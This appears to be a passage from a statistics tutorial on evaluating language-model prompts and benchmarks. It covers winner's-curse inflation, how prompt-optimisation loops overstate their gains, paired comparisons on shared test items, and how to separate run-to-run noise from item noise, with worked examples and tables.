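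Removing luck may not fully explain such a reversal. In the main experiments, SIREN weights each prompt in proportion to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1. If one prompt scores 0.8 and another 0.7, they get weights of about 52.5% and 47.5%, so the estimate is about 0.75, even if the team would deploy the prompt that scores 0.8. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their weighted rule may estimate something other than the performance of the prompt the search returns. A team that will deploy one particular prompt would do better to score that prompt on unused items.

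The inflation of the top score varies a lot between benchmarks. Xu and colleagues estimated it on 14 benchmarks and found values from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with seven above 1 point. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new leader's score on the drawn tasks exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average difference to estimate the inflation at the benchmark's full size.

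As a check, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It applies to the top score regardless of which model earned it, so it may be wrong for a particular model. Which model is best is also often uncertain. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 models are in a leading group that the benchmark cannot rank.

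Reusing the same items round after round makes the inflation larger. In a pre-registered study, Hu and Tang let language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and kept a rewrite whenever it scored higher. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. With 16 validation items, two existing prompt optimisers also overstated their gains, GEPA by up to 26 points and MIPROv2 by up to 7.

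Such a loop can overstate a gain even if it considers only one rewrite per round. Suppose a rewrite is truly worse than the current instruction by one standard error. The loop accepts it only if chance makes it score higher, so when it is accepted, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

In Hu and Tang's whole runs, none of the stricter rules they tested for accepting rewrites did better than keeping the higher-scoring instruction. They suggest this may be because an instruction that got a lucky score is harder to beat on the same items, so later rewrites already face a stricter threshold.

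They recommend reporting the total gain by scoring the first and last instructions on items the loop never used for selection. With 64 such items, the average bias disappears, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points.

### Two prompts tested on the same items

When two prompts use the same test items, an unusually easy set raises both scores. The errors in those scores are therefore correlated, and only the items on which the prompts' results differ help show which prompt is better.

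Suppose the original prompt succeeds on 50% of 400 items and an edited prompt on 55%. If each prompt had its own 400 items, the difference would have a standard error of 3.5 points. Now suppose they faced the same items, with only the edited prompt succeeding on 10% and only the original on 5%. The variance of the difference per item is the share of items on which the prompts disagree, minus the square of the average difference:

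0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475.

The standard error is √(0.1475/400), or 1.9 points, and the 95% interval for the gain narrows from [−1.9, 11.9] points to [1.2, 8.8] points.

Correlation also changes the winner's curse, because luck shared by all the prompts does not affect which one scores highest. Suppose a team compares 100 edits with the original prompt, all 101 prompts have a true success rate of 50%, and any two disagree on 15% of items. The scores of any two prompts then have a correlation of 0.7. The team picks the edit with the highest score and computes an unadjusted 95% interval.

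| What the team reports | Test items | Average overstatement | Half-width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's success rate | 400 different items per prompt | 6.3 points | 4.9 points | 8% |
| Winner's success rate | Same 400 items | 3.4 points | 4.9 points | 75% |
| Winner's gain over the original | 400 different items per prompt | 6.3 points | 6.9 points | 60% |
| Winner's gain over the original | Same 400 items | 3.4 points | 3.8 points | 60% |

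Testing every prompt on the same items nearly halves the overstatement. It greatly improves coverage for the winner's success rate, but not for its gain, because the interval for the gain shrinks by the same proportion as the bias. The max-t method can correct the paired interval for selection while keeping the benefit of the shared items.

Hu and Tang found this pattern in their own data. Between 40% and 56% of the noise in their measured gains was shared, because every rewrite was compared with the same current instruction. Shared noise affects whether the top-scoring rewrite appears to beat the current instruction, but not which rewrite scores highest.

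### Noise from runs and noise from items

A benchmark score varies for two reasons. The model may succeed in one run and fail in another on the same item, and a different set of items might have been easier or harder. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by defining each item's average score over repeated runs. With *n* items and *m* runs on each, the variance of a prompt's overall score is

V_items/*n* + V_runs/(*n* × *m*),

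where V_items is the variance of those averages across items, and V_runs is the typical variance between runs on one item. Running each item more often reduces only the second term.

Suppose a prompt succeeds half the time overall, and its success rate varies across items with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Then V_items is 0.09 and V_runs is 0.16.

| Items | Runs per item | Total runs | Standard error |
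|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 4.8 points |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 1.6 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.8 points |

A team with 4,000 runs on only 40 items would know the success rate on those items almost exactly, but would know less about other items than a team that ran 400 items once each. An interval that treats the 4,000 runs as independent would have a half-width of 1.5 points, but a claim about items in general needs a half-width of 9.4 points.

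When the team compares two prompts on the same items, item difficulty largely cancels, but an edit may still help on some items more than on others. Suppose the team tests 100 edits on 400 items and knows the original prompt's success rate on each item. Suppose also that no edit has any effect on average, but each edit's effect varies across items with a standard deviation of 20 points. With one run per item and V_runs still 0.16, the winner's measured effect is too high by 5.6 points on average. Fresh runs on the same items would remove 4.5 points of this. The other 1.1 points would remain because the winner also happens to suit these particular items.

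With 10 runs per item, the overstatement falls to 3.0 points, but 2.1 of those come from the choice of items. Rerunning the same items would then remove less than a third of the overstatement, whereas testing on new items would remove all of it.

Each CHIVE claim concerns one prompt, so only random variation between runs matters. Thirty fresh runs of the original randomNum prompt and 30 of the edited one would be enough to check the effect on that script. A researcher would have to sample other scripts to claim that misleading parameter names cause Gemma's coding mistakes in general.
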